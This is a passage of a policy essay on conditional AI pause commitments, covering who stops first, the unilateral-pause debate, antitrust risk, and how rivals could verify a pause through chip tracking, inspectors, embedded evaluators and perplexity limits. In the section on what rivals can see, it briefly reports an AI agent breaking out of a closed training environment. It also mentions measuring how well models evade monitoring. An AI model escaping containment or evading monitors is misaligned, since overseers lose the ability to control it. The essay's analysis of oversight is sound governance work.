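By the end of 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said that they wanted to slow down, or would stop if everyone else did. Even if they all meant it, the race could continue, because a promise to stop if others do does not commit anyone to stopping first.

### Three promises and no pause

Suppose developers A, B and C each promise to stop training once the other two have stopped. They all keep their promises if all three stop, but also if nobody stops, because then nobody's condition is met. If A stops alone, B and C can keep training without breaking their promises, since each still sees the other training. The promises bind someone only after two developers have stopped, and those two had no duty to stop. With ten developers making the same promise, nine would have to stop first.

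A single developer that stops therefore cannot break the deadlock if everyone is waiting for everyone else, but it can if some developers need fewer rivals to stop first. Suppose B would stop once any one rival had stopped, and C once two had. If A stops, B follows, and then C does. Hassabis's condition in Davos was the strictest possible, that every other company and country join. Developers could make a pause much more likely just by announcing which rivals, and how many, would have to stop before they did.

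### Fixing a common start

The three developers can also each sign a pledge to stop on 1 March if all three have signed by then. Each can see the others' signatures before it has to stop.

In the earlier stag hunt, a company had to be 75 per cent sure that its rival would stop before it stopped itself. It can sign without that confidence, because if the rival does not sign, both go on racing as they would have anyway. Trust matters only after both have signed, when a company should stop if it thinks the chance that its rival will secretly carry on is less than one in four. In a prisoner's dilemma the signatures achieve little, because a company does best by signing and then cheating.

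The signing threshold is hard to choose. If every developer must sign, each one has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have never done so. A lower threshold is easier to reach but leaves non-signers free to overtake the signers.

Companies may also hesitate to sign a pledge in public, because if no others join, the company that signed has still revealed to its investors that it would rather go slower. A neutral party, such as an auditor, could collect the pledges in confidence and publish them only once enough companies had signed. The companies would then have to trust that party to keep the pledges secret and count them honestly.

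A proposal of May 2026 applied the idea to individual researchers. Each would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers at the frontier labs made the same pledge. They could take leave or work only on safety. A website would publish a running total for each lab under a code name, so that researchers could see how close they were to the threshold without exposing themselves to their employers. The proposal was inspired by a moratorium among biologists who had pioneered research towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and stopped because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

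Even a pledge whose conditions were never met would show how many insiders were willing to make a personal sacrifice. But the website would have to confirm, without revealing anyone's identity, that each signatory worked at a lab. Foreign researchers on US work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find another sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse consequences. A walkout would slow the labs less as AI took over more of the research.

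### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, people who feared advanced AI disagreed about whether one company should stop developing it even if others did not. Scott Alexander argued in *Against SURA* (2026) that it should not. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies and countries must stop regardless of what their rivals do and that worried employees should quit. He complained that its supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

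Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. If governments fail to agree on one, his Plan C is for the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival lasts, and "burn the lead" on alignment research. This is the surgical pause of the 2023 debate, shared among several companies. They would start the pause only on the brink of superintelligence, because they could then use very advanced AI for the research. Alexander admits that this is dangerous, but he thinks a careful company that stopped now would ruin Plan C and increase the chance of a global pause by a tiny amount at most.

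In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Nicholas Decker defends keeping a lead because a company well ahead of its rivals can do extra monitoring and delay a risky model. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause in 2026 would waste the lead. He also expects that nobody will ever be able to prove that alignment is solved, so a pause lasting until someone did would never end.

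Both arguments assume that a company can keep its lead until it needs it. StanislavKrym, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Decker is right that the danger is at least three years away, today's leader may well have lost its lead by then.

Geoffrey Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's plan, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped capability research. The pause could cover only frontier training runs, or small experiments as well. The company moves the staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off, and if nobody follows, it starts training again. It defines the pause around its own teams and projects, which is much easier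 than negotiating a definition with competitors. Later, it works with other companies and countries to bring their definitions together.

Alexander's fallback depends on companies promising to pause together when the time comes, and Irving doubts that such promises are easier to obtain than a pause. Each company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies do not usually do. Anthropic's commitments in Appendix A have the same weakness.

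Irving's plan still requires the company to judge, after a few months, whether anyone has followed. The answer may be unclear, since a rival might have slowed only slightly or just promised to, and the company stays paused while it decides. The company could plan to resume on a set date unless a named rival has stopped by then, but a rival that knew the date could wait for it to pass.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), accepts that a global pause is unlikely enough for the fallback to matter, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees that stopping must damage the fallback. He thinks extreme versions of SURA could damage it, but he expects, though he is unsure, that reasonable ones would help on balance. He also argues that people who believe they are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good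 reason to continue, and that when they stop, they should ideally tell others to stop too.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) argues that it amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race for AI. In both cases people reason that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it first. Buterin criticises the fallback using Alexander's own earlier distinction between argument, which favours whoever is right, and "symmetric" weapons such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Racing for a lead is symmetric because every company can regard itself as the careful one. If all of them race to gain a lead they can use for safety, none may end up with one.

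Alexander's answer appears in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he does not think the next step would then be to press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". For example, he would like every country to sign a disarmament treaty, but he does not think any country should scrap all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace prefers the analogy of a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one, and asks whether its staff should stay.

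The disarmament analogy is a good objection to a permanent stop, but a weaker one to Irving's temporary pause. A country that has scrapped its weapons cannot quickly get them back, but a company that has paused for three months still has its models, chips and staff, much as Kennedy kept his arsenal when he stopped testing in the atmosphere. Alexander and Irving therefore disagree mostly about how far a company would fall behind in those months and whether it could catch up.

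### What an unanswered pause costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gains 10 from pausing first if its rivals follow and loses 1 if they do not. If p is the chance that they follow, the average gain is 10p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A company could then reasonably pause first even if it expected its rivals to follow only one time in ten.

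Here p is the extra chance of a general pause that the company creates by stopping first. It doesn't include the chance that rivals would have stopped anyway. For other payoffs, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

| Situation | Value if matched | Cost if unmatched | Chance of being followed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Safety work done during the pause makes up half the cost | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
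| Only some rivals follow, so the pause achieves less | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Even chance of losing the lead for good, at a cost of 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 35% |
| Certain to lose the lead for good | 10 | 10 | 50% |

A company that pauses first gains even when no rival follows if its safety work is worth more than the ground it loses to them. Moving researchers to alignment, as Irving suggests, makes that more likely.

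Whether a company can recover its lead after a pause depends on how AI advances affect later research. Suppose a pause leaves it three months behind a rival. If it can learn from what its rivals publish and release, and closes 5 per cent of the gap each month, it will be about 1.6 months behind after a year. But if the rival's better AI speeds up the rival's own research, and the gap widens by 5 per cent a month, it will be about 5.4 months behind. In 2023, a pause would probably have done little lasting damage to a company's position. The damage would be greater now that AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, though a pause that rivals match is also more valuable if the danger is closer.

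Investors could also make it harder to recover from a pause. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy argues that heavy investment drives much of the current progress, and that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter" because the momentum would be hard to restart. This would matter most after a general pause, since the money can move to rivals when only one company stops. The post also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. For anyone who accepts this and believes that a pause would end that way, even a pause that rivals matched would be worse than no pause, so no probability of their following would justify pausing first.

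A post from June 2026, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, is more hopeful about how much a company would lose by pausing first. It proposes that Anthropic pause capabilities work for three months, let outsiders verify the pause, and ask the other labs to join. It argues that competitors could not catch up much in that time, and that Anthropic's earlier refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude seemed to help its business more than hurt it. A commenter replied that a company can pause unilaterally only once and that other labs are very unlikely to follow.

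If a company has only one attempt at a pause, it also has to consider when to make it. Suppose the chance that rivals would follow is 15 per cent today and would be 30 per cent next year, once better ways of checking on rivals exist. With the starting figures, pausing now is worth 0.65 and pausing next year is worth 2.3. Pausing now is better than never pausing, but waiting a year is better still, unless by then the race has become too dangerous or the company has lost the position that made others notice.

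### Companies that held back in 2026

Several companies held something back on their own in 2026. In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. On 9 June it announced, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

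The June post treats the Mythos decision as evidence that restraint attracts attention when it costs a company sales. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal office for information security, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. But she is a government official who was reacting to news about hacking, and it is hard to separate the effect of the model's abilities from that of holding it back.

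In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Six weeks after that report, Anthropic published the safety documentation for its new model, Mythos 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

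No rival responded to either decision by announcing a pause in its own training. But neither decision is a good test of Irving's plan, because both companies withheld a finished model while continuing to develop others, and neither company asked anyone else to do the same. OpenAI withheld its model because of a fault in that model, so a competitor with a different model had nothing to match.

Anthropic's delay in November came closer, because it affected training. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained its next models, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project doubt it will slow AI progress much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland reports their estimate that putting off one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities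 by only two or three days, though they think this is slightly too low. They expect a longer delay from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. That would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over its own development.

A company can therefore give up so little by pausing that rivals don't have much reason to notice. If it loses 0.1 when rivals don't match its pause, a 1 per cent chance that they will follow is enough to justify pausing, but such a small sacrifice may not have even that chance of being followed.

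Amodei calls his theory of why competitors copy good practice the "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He believes this works better for the leading company, but concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but replies that Anthropic also draws its rivals into the race for superintelligence, and could set an example from second place. The effect is also likely to be strongest for practices that require little sacrifice from a rival, and matching a pause would require far more than publishing a risk report.

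### Agreeing to stop under antitrust law

American companies that agreed to stop together would face a legal risk that a company stopping alone would not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Nicholas Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell their products.

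Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that courts might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, class actions and triple damages, so they may advise against an agreement that courts would eventually have upheld.

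The risk of moving first depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others then pause work on similar models. The developers could do this voluntarily, through an auditor, or under a formal agreement. The table gives his assessment of how each version, and a law, would handle the problem of who moves first.

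| Design | Does it fix a common start? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | No | Little |
| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Yes | Intermediate |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement | Yes | High |
| A law requires all of them to stop | Yes | Largely disappears |

Without a law, the arrangements that break the deadlock are legally dangerous. A signing threshold with a date is clearly an agreement. The notices, inspections and penalties that would make it work are too, and Felstead points out that they would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement exists. Having a neutral party hold the pledges reduces the risk but does not remove it, because one developer's failed test would still stop another's work.

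Irving's plan has an advantage here, because a company that stops on its own has made no agreement with anyone. Its rivals could lawfully each decide to follow. But if they had publicly promised to stop in return, a plaintiff might argue that the promises amounted to an agreement.

The US government could reduce the legal risk without passing a law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. They could use that guidance to specify when they would judge a joint pause under the rule of reason, but the guidance would not bind state attorneys general or prevent private lawsuits.

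Congress could go further by requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds. Companies obeying a statute would not be conspiring, and the statute would give them a common start date. Felstead thought in June that no such law was imminent. Amodei's proposed legislation would require a waiting period, rather than a stop, of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland and colleagues estimate that this would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, if the waiting period took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement.

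An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so governments, rather than companies, would have to decide who stops first. Lifland's answer resembles Irving's on a larger scale. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

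## What rivals can see

A company or country that stops first has to find out whether its rivals have stopped too. An army under gas attack usually knows within hours. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and, if it is above ground, spreads fallout across borders. A training run is harder to observe because it takes place inside a data centre, on chips that can go on serving customers after training stops. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a closed training environment. A rival watching from outside would have struggled to notice that pause.

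In its June essay, Anthropic distinguished detecting signs of a breach from the higher standard of verifying that a rival has stopped. It argued that even detection is difficult, partly because training uses general-purpose inputs. It added that governments took decades to build the inspections and trust behind agreements such as the INF Treaty, and wrote that "we don't have that long". In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), Gordon Goldstein says he thinks the company still understated the problem. Anthropic did not mention China, and he believes nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the supply of AI chips, including with physical devices.

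*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when companies improved their models mainly by making pretraining runs bigger, regulators could track the runs through chip and energy use and roughly predict what a run of a given size would produce. Companies now make much of their progress in other ways, so this method reveals less.

### What counts as a pause

Before anyone can check a pause, the parties have to agree on what it forbids. In 2026 companies used the word "pause" for different things. OpenAI's September pause covered training and testing, while Anthropic's delay in November covered one pretraining run and left other research going. Amodei had written in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two honest inspectors could therefore have disagreed in December about whether Anthropic had paused.

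In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work should count toward a limit on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The definition has to slow progress when companies obey it, even if they relabel their work to get around it, and reasonable experts have to agree on how it applies in most cases. Westover and Sheffield would exempt some work so that companies can use their remaining chips for safety research and outsiders can still use the models, although counting everything an AI company does would be simpler. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt work that advances capabilities. They treat activities that need little computing power as negligible.

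That last choice is open to question. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a 2025 study of the new algorithms used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these algorithms with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, whereas a large training run uses thousands of chips. A company could therefore stay within its limit and keep finding better algorithms, though it would learn less about which ones work in a large model, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at scale.

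A pause that rivals can check needs named activities, a measurable limit on each, a start date, a list of exceptions and a judge. For example, developers could agree that from 1 March none of them will start a pretraining run above a set number of operations or use more than a fifth of its computing power for capabilities research, and that an auditor will rule on borderline projects. However, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that proving a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations does not prove that the limit makes anyone safer.

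### Four activities to check

| Activity | What outsiders could look for | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Thousands of chips working for months | Undeclared data centres |
| Small research experiments | Code, experiment logs and what researchers say | They need too few chips to stand out |
| AI doing AI research | The share of research that AI does and the speed of progress | AI systems are easy to copy, and companies keep the evidence secret |
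| Release | New products | Models that a company uses only internally |

Large training runs are the easiest kind of development to check, and Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips over several months. A limit on pretraining alone would miss reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on its answers.

Small experiments are harder to detect. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, considers a cluster of eight such chips effectively undetectable. He suggests monitoring researchers as well as chips, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. He also guesses that if governments made the research a crime, the ban by itself would cut total effort to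 between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. A voluntary pledge would have no such effect on researchers outside the companies that made it.

The number of people to watch matters less as AI takes over the research. Scher notes that anyone can copy an AI system, and that small models running on ordinary computers are much harder to find than human experts. But closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Rivals could use these figures to check a pause only if every developer reported them and calculated them the same way.

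A promise not to release new models would be easy to check, because anyone can see a release. But it would do little by itself to slow research, because a company can keep a model private and use it to build the next one.

### Counting chips and checking their work

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of large-scale computing into two jobs. Inspectors have to establish that the work a developer declares is what the developer says it is, and that the developer has declared everything. The second job covers both unexplained work in known data centres and chips at undeclared sites.

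*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report from MIRI, says hidden data centres are hard to find and recommends tracking chips instead. Scher notes that only a few companies, including TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung, make the most advanced chips, so a register could follow each chip from the factory to its owner. Inspectors would need another way to trace chips sold before the register began.

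Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing, and Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this. Security features built into the chip could log its activity. Devices attached to the cables between chips could record the data passing through them, and inspectors would compare that data with the declared work. Inspectors could instead rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the claimed result, and use power meters to check that the declared jobs account for everything the data centre did.

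The last method works like an audit. Suppose the meters suggest that a data centre did 100 units of work in a month, but the developer's declared and tested jobs add up to 92. Inspectors then have to decide whether the other 8 reflect measurement error, inefficient software or a hidden training run.

These methods are mostly not ready. Chipmakers already include some of the necessary security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers still have to design and build suitable devices, and governments need small computer clusters that both sides trust to analyse the results. Their paper does outline a plausible solution to every obstacle it identifies. The MIRI report lists methods that will be available in time only if research starts early, and warns that it may be very hard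 to build any that withstand an opponent with highly capable AI.

Checking can also do harm. A device that copies the traffic between chips could leak the model, and a device that can shut chips down gives power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large uses of computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

### Inspectors, staff and spies

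Human inspectors can start checking sooner. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes similar resident auditors at leading AI companies. For suspected secret projects, he suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge the host country has accepted. Researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments, so a search has a fair chance of finding evidence.

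The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one. Doing so means publicly accusing another government, so members may consider it too politically risky on mere suspicion. Routine inspections avoid this problem because they involve no accusation.

Employees of a developer know things that meters cannot record. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, so that a company would need several people to lie in order to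 cheat.

Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes ready to use, but are unsure how well they work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. As AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know, and whistleblowing becomes less reliable. Baker and colleagues have similar doubts about interviews, which depend on whether people can lie undetected, and about intelligence agencies, whose findings are hard for outsiders to check. If an American agency reported a secret Chinese training run, Chinese officials could dismiss the report, and American companies would have to take it on trust.

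### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's embedded evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. He calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pacing and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish findings without its editorial control. The company plans to take evaluators from several organisations.

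The evidence that would convince OpenAI that Anthropic had slowed down would also help OpenAI catch up, so Anthropic won't hand it over. But Anthropic might show it to an evaluator that tells OpenAI only whether Anthropic is complying.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, as well as confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. This is a small precedent for rivals accepting the same evaluator, though METR was assessing risk rather than checking a pause.

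METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it cut this evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the company had made cuts. A rival therefore had to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the grounds for it. Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators that they may publish without its editorial control, but that promise will be worth less to a rival if it permits similar cuts.

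The other limit is that METR found the evidence unclear even with inside access. Much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Greater access reduces the risk that a company hides something, but a checker with all the documents may still not know what they mean.

Evaluators also report on the company that lets them in. When Anthropic invites them, others can trust it more easily, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI or a Chinese developer. Its condition for slowing down becomes easier to meet only if other developers also admit evaluators.

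### Limits set by perplexity

In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed something simpler to check, a model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. For each piece of text in a test, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability), and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. Better models have lower loss and lower perplexity. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, while one that always gives it three quarters has a loss of about 0.29 and a perplexity of 1.33.

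On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, developers would promise not to cross them until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools for monitoring it. OpenAI also published its own models' losses, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the latest models. Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which could be loosened as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say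 where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

A single number appeals to a checker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make one set of test texts for all the companies. But rivals may want to check each other's measurements before they rely on a number, as with the limits on the size of underground nuclear tests.

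On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he also published Anthropic's loss figures and listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the drawbacks in detail in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit", 2026).

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a scale of overall capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of this difference (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

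Kaplan also argued that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model that could never write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing one. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but companies also change their training methods for ordinary reasons, and it may be unclear which changes count as cheating. Larsen and colleagues want competent auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Using loss as a measure therefore still requires someone with an evaluator's access.

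A limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues add that a pause could become less stable the longer it lasts, because companies under a perplexity limit could keep discovering better algorithms without using them. A thief could take these algorithms, or a company that broke the limit could use them to catch up quickly, much as the growing stock of chips shortens a cheat's path in Gan's model. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well, but that research includes the small experiments that outsiders are least likely to detect.

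They still support the proposal, because a flawed common standard would slow development and the companies could amend it later. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of what matters, but applying them takes more judgement than using a loss score. In October, METR found the research speed-up hard to interpret.

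### When an alarm is wrong

Any method of checking will miss some violations and report some that did not happen. Suppose that 10 per cent of developers cheat, and that inspectors detect 90 per cent of the cheats but also raise false alarms about 5 per cent of honest developers. Out of 1,000 developers, 100 would cheat, and inspectors would catch 90 of them. They would also raise false alarms about 45 of the 900 honest ones. An alarm would therefore be right in 90 cases out of 135, or two-thirds of the time.

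The answer depends heavily on how much cheating people expect beforehand. The last column assumes a second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first check's.

| Chance of cheating before the check | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |

Two governments can therefore reasonably disagree about the same alarm. One that trusted its rival will think the alarm is probably a mistake, while one that already suspected its rival will feel almost certain that the alarm is real. Silence from the inspectors is more informative, and lowers a 10 per cent suspicion to about 1 per cent.

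False alarms also add up across developers. If five developers are all honest, the chance that inspectors wrongly accuse at least one of them in a round of checks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With checks every three months, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 64 per cent, and the first would come after about 13 months on average.

False alarms would undermine any rule under which developers automatically resume training when an alarm sounds. Even if five developers all wanted the pause and kept to it, a false alarm would probably end it within about a year. The first false alarm would also lead to real violations. If A resumed because of a false report about B, inspectors would correctly report that A was training, and C would resume because of A. Repeated-game strategies that forgive some apparent breaches, or that punish only for a set period, reduce the damage but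 do not prevent the first mistake.

Adding more methods of checking can make false accusations more likely. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, so that a cheat who gets past one may be caught by another. If each layer had a 5 per cent rate of false alarms and any one of them could trigger retaliation, an honest developer would face a 26 per cent chance of accusation in every round. With five honest developers, the chance that at least one was accused would be 79 per cent. If two checks have to agree before anyone retaliates, that chance falls to about 1 per cent a round, but inspectors catch 81 per cent of cheats instead of 90. Requiring agreement helps this much only if the checks' errors are independent, and two teams that rely on the same faulty power meter will make the same mistake.

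A better response to a first alarm is usually to investigate further. The law of reprisals similarly requires inquiry and warning before retaliation. A developer could demand that its rival accept an inspection within days, and meanwhile prepare to resume training if the rival refused. If the developer had to choose at once, resuming would make sense only if ignoring a real cheat would do more than half as much harm as wrongly ending a working pause, because the alarm is twice as likely to be right as wrong.

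The 90 and 5 per cent figures are invented. Many of the technical methods have yet to be built or stress-tested, so their real error rates are unknown. A state determined to hide a project would presumably be caught much less often than a company with resident auditors.

Whether rivals have time to investigate an alarm depends on how quickly a cheat could gain a decisive lead. In Gan's example, a cheat would still need almost six months of secret work two years into a pause, which leaves ample time for a two-week inspection. If AI-driven research cut those six months to a few weeks, developers would be tempted to resume at the first alarm, even though a third of such alarms would be false.

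## When the condition becomes cover

A false alarm can end a pause that every developer wanted to keep, and a developer that wants to end a pause can invent an alarm. More generally, a government or company can use a conditional promise as cover, to hide or excuse conduct that the promise seems to rule out. It can falsely accuse a rival of breaking the rule first and present its own breach as a response. It can keep the promise in public while its staff break it in secret. Or it can attach a condition so unlikely or so vague that the promise never requires anything.

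The history of chemical and biological weapons includes well-documented false accusations and secret programmes. Critics of AI companies mostly complain that the companies' conditions for pausing are empty, which is harder to prove because a company can set an empty condition without lying.

### Blaming the enemy

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. It killed hundreds of men, perhaps more than a thousand. In 1899 Germany had agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. It now argued that a cylinder was not a projectile, and that in any case its enemies had used gas first. On 17 April a German army bulletin had accused the British of using shells and bombs filled with asphyxiating gas east of Ypres the previous day.

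The British had no such weapons and did not release chlorine until that September. German soldiers had finished digging in their cylinders by 11 April, five days before the supposed British attack, and were waiting for the right wind. Allied governments knew at once that the accusation was false, but people in neutral countries could not check it. The dates that disprove it became widely known only after the war.

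Germany's complaint against France was partly true, since French soldiers had fired tear-gas cartridges in 1914. But Germany had also fired irritant shells before Ypres, and it did not warn that it would use chlorine if the French did not stop. Chlorine was also far deadlier than anything the French had used.

Italy made a different excuse in Ethiopia, which it invaded in October 1935. The Ethiopians had no gas, so Italy could not claim to be replying in kind. When the League of Nations took up Ethiopia's complaints in the spring of 1936, Italy argued that the Geneva Protocol still allowed reprisals for atrocities. It accused Ethiopian forces of mutilating prisoners and using expanding bullets. Some of the atrocities were real. On 26 December 1935, for example, Ethiopians killed Tito Minniti, a captured Italian airman.

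However, Italian aircraft had begun dropping mustard gas in northern Ethiopia on about 22 December, before Minniti died. Mussolini had authorised one of his generals to use gas as early as 27 October, as a last resort to overcome resistance or in case of a counter-attack. Neither purpose was to make the Ethiopians obey the law of war. Foreign doctors reported gas burns within months, and Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League in June 1936. But Mussolini's telegrams authorising gas stayed in the archives for decades, and the Italian defence ministry did not admit to using gas until 1996.

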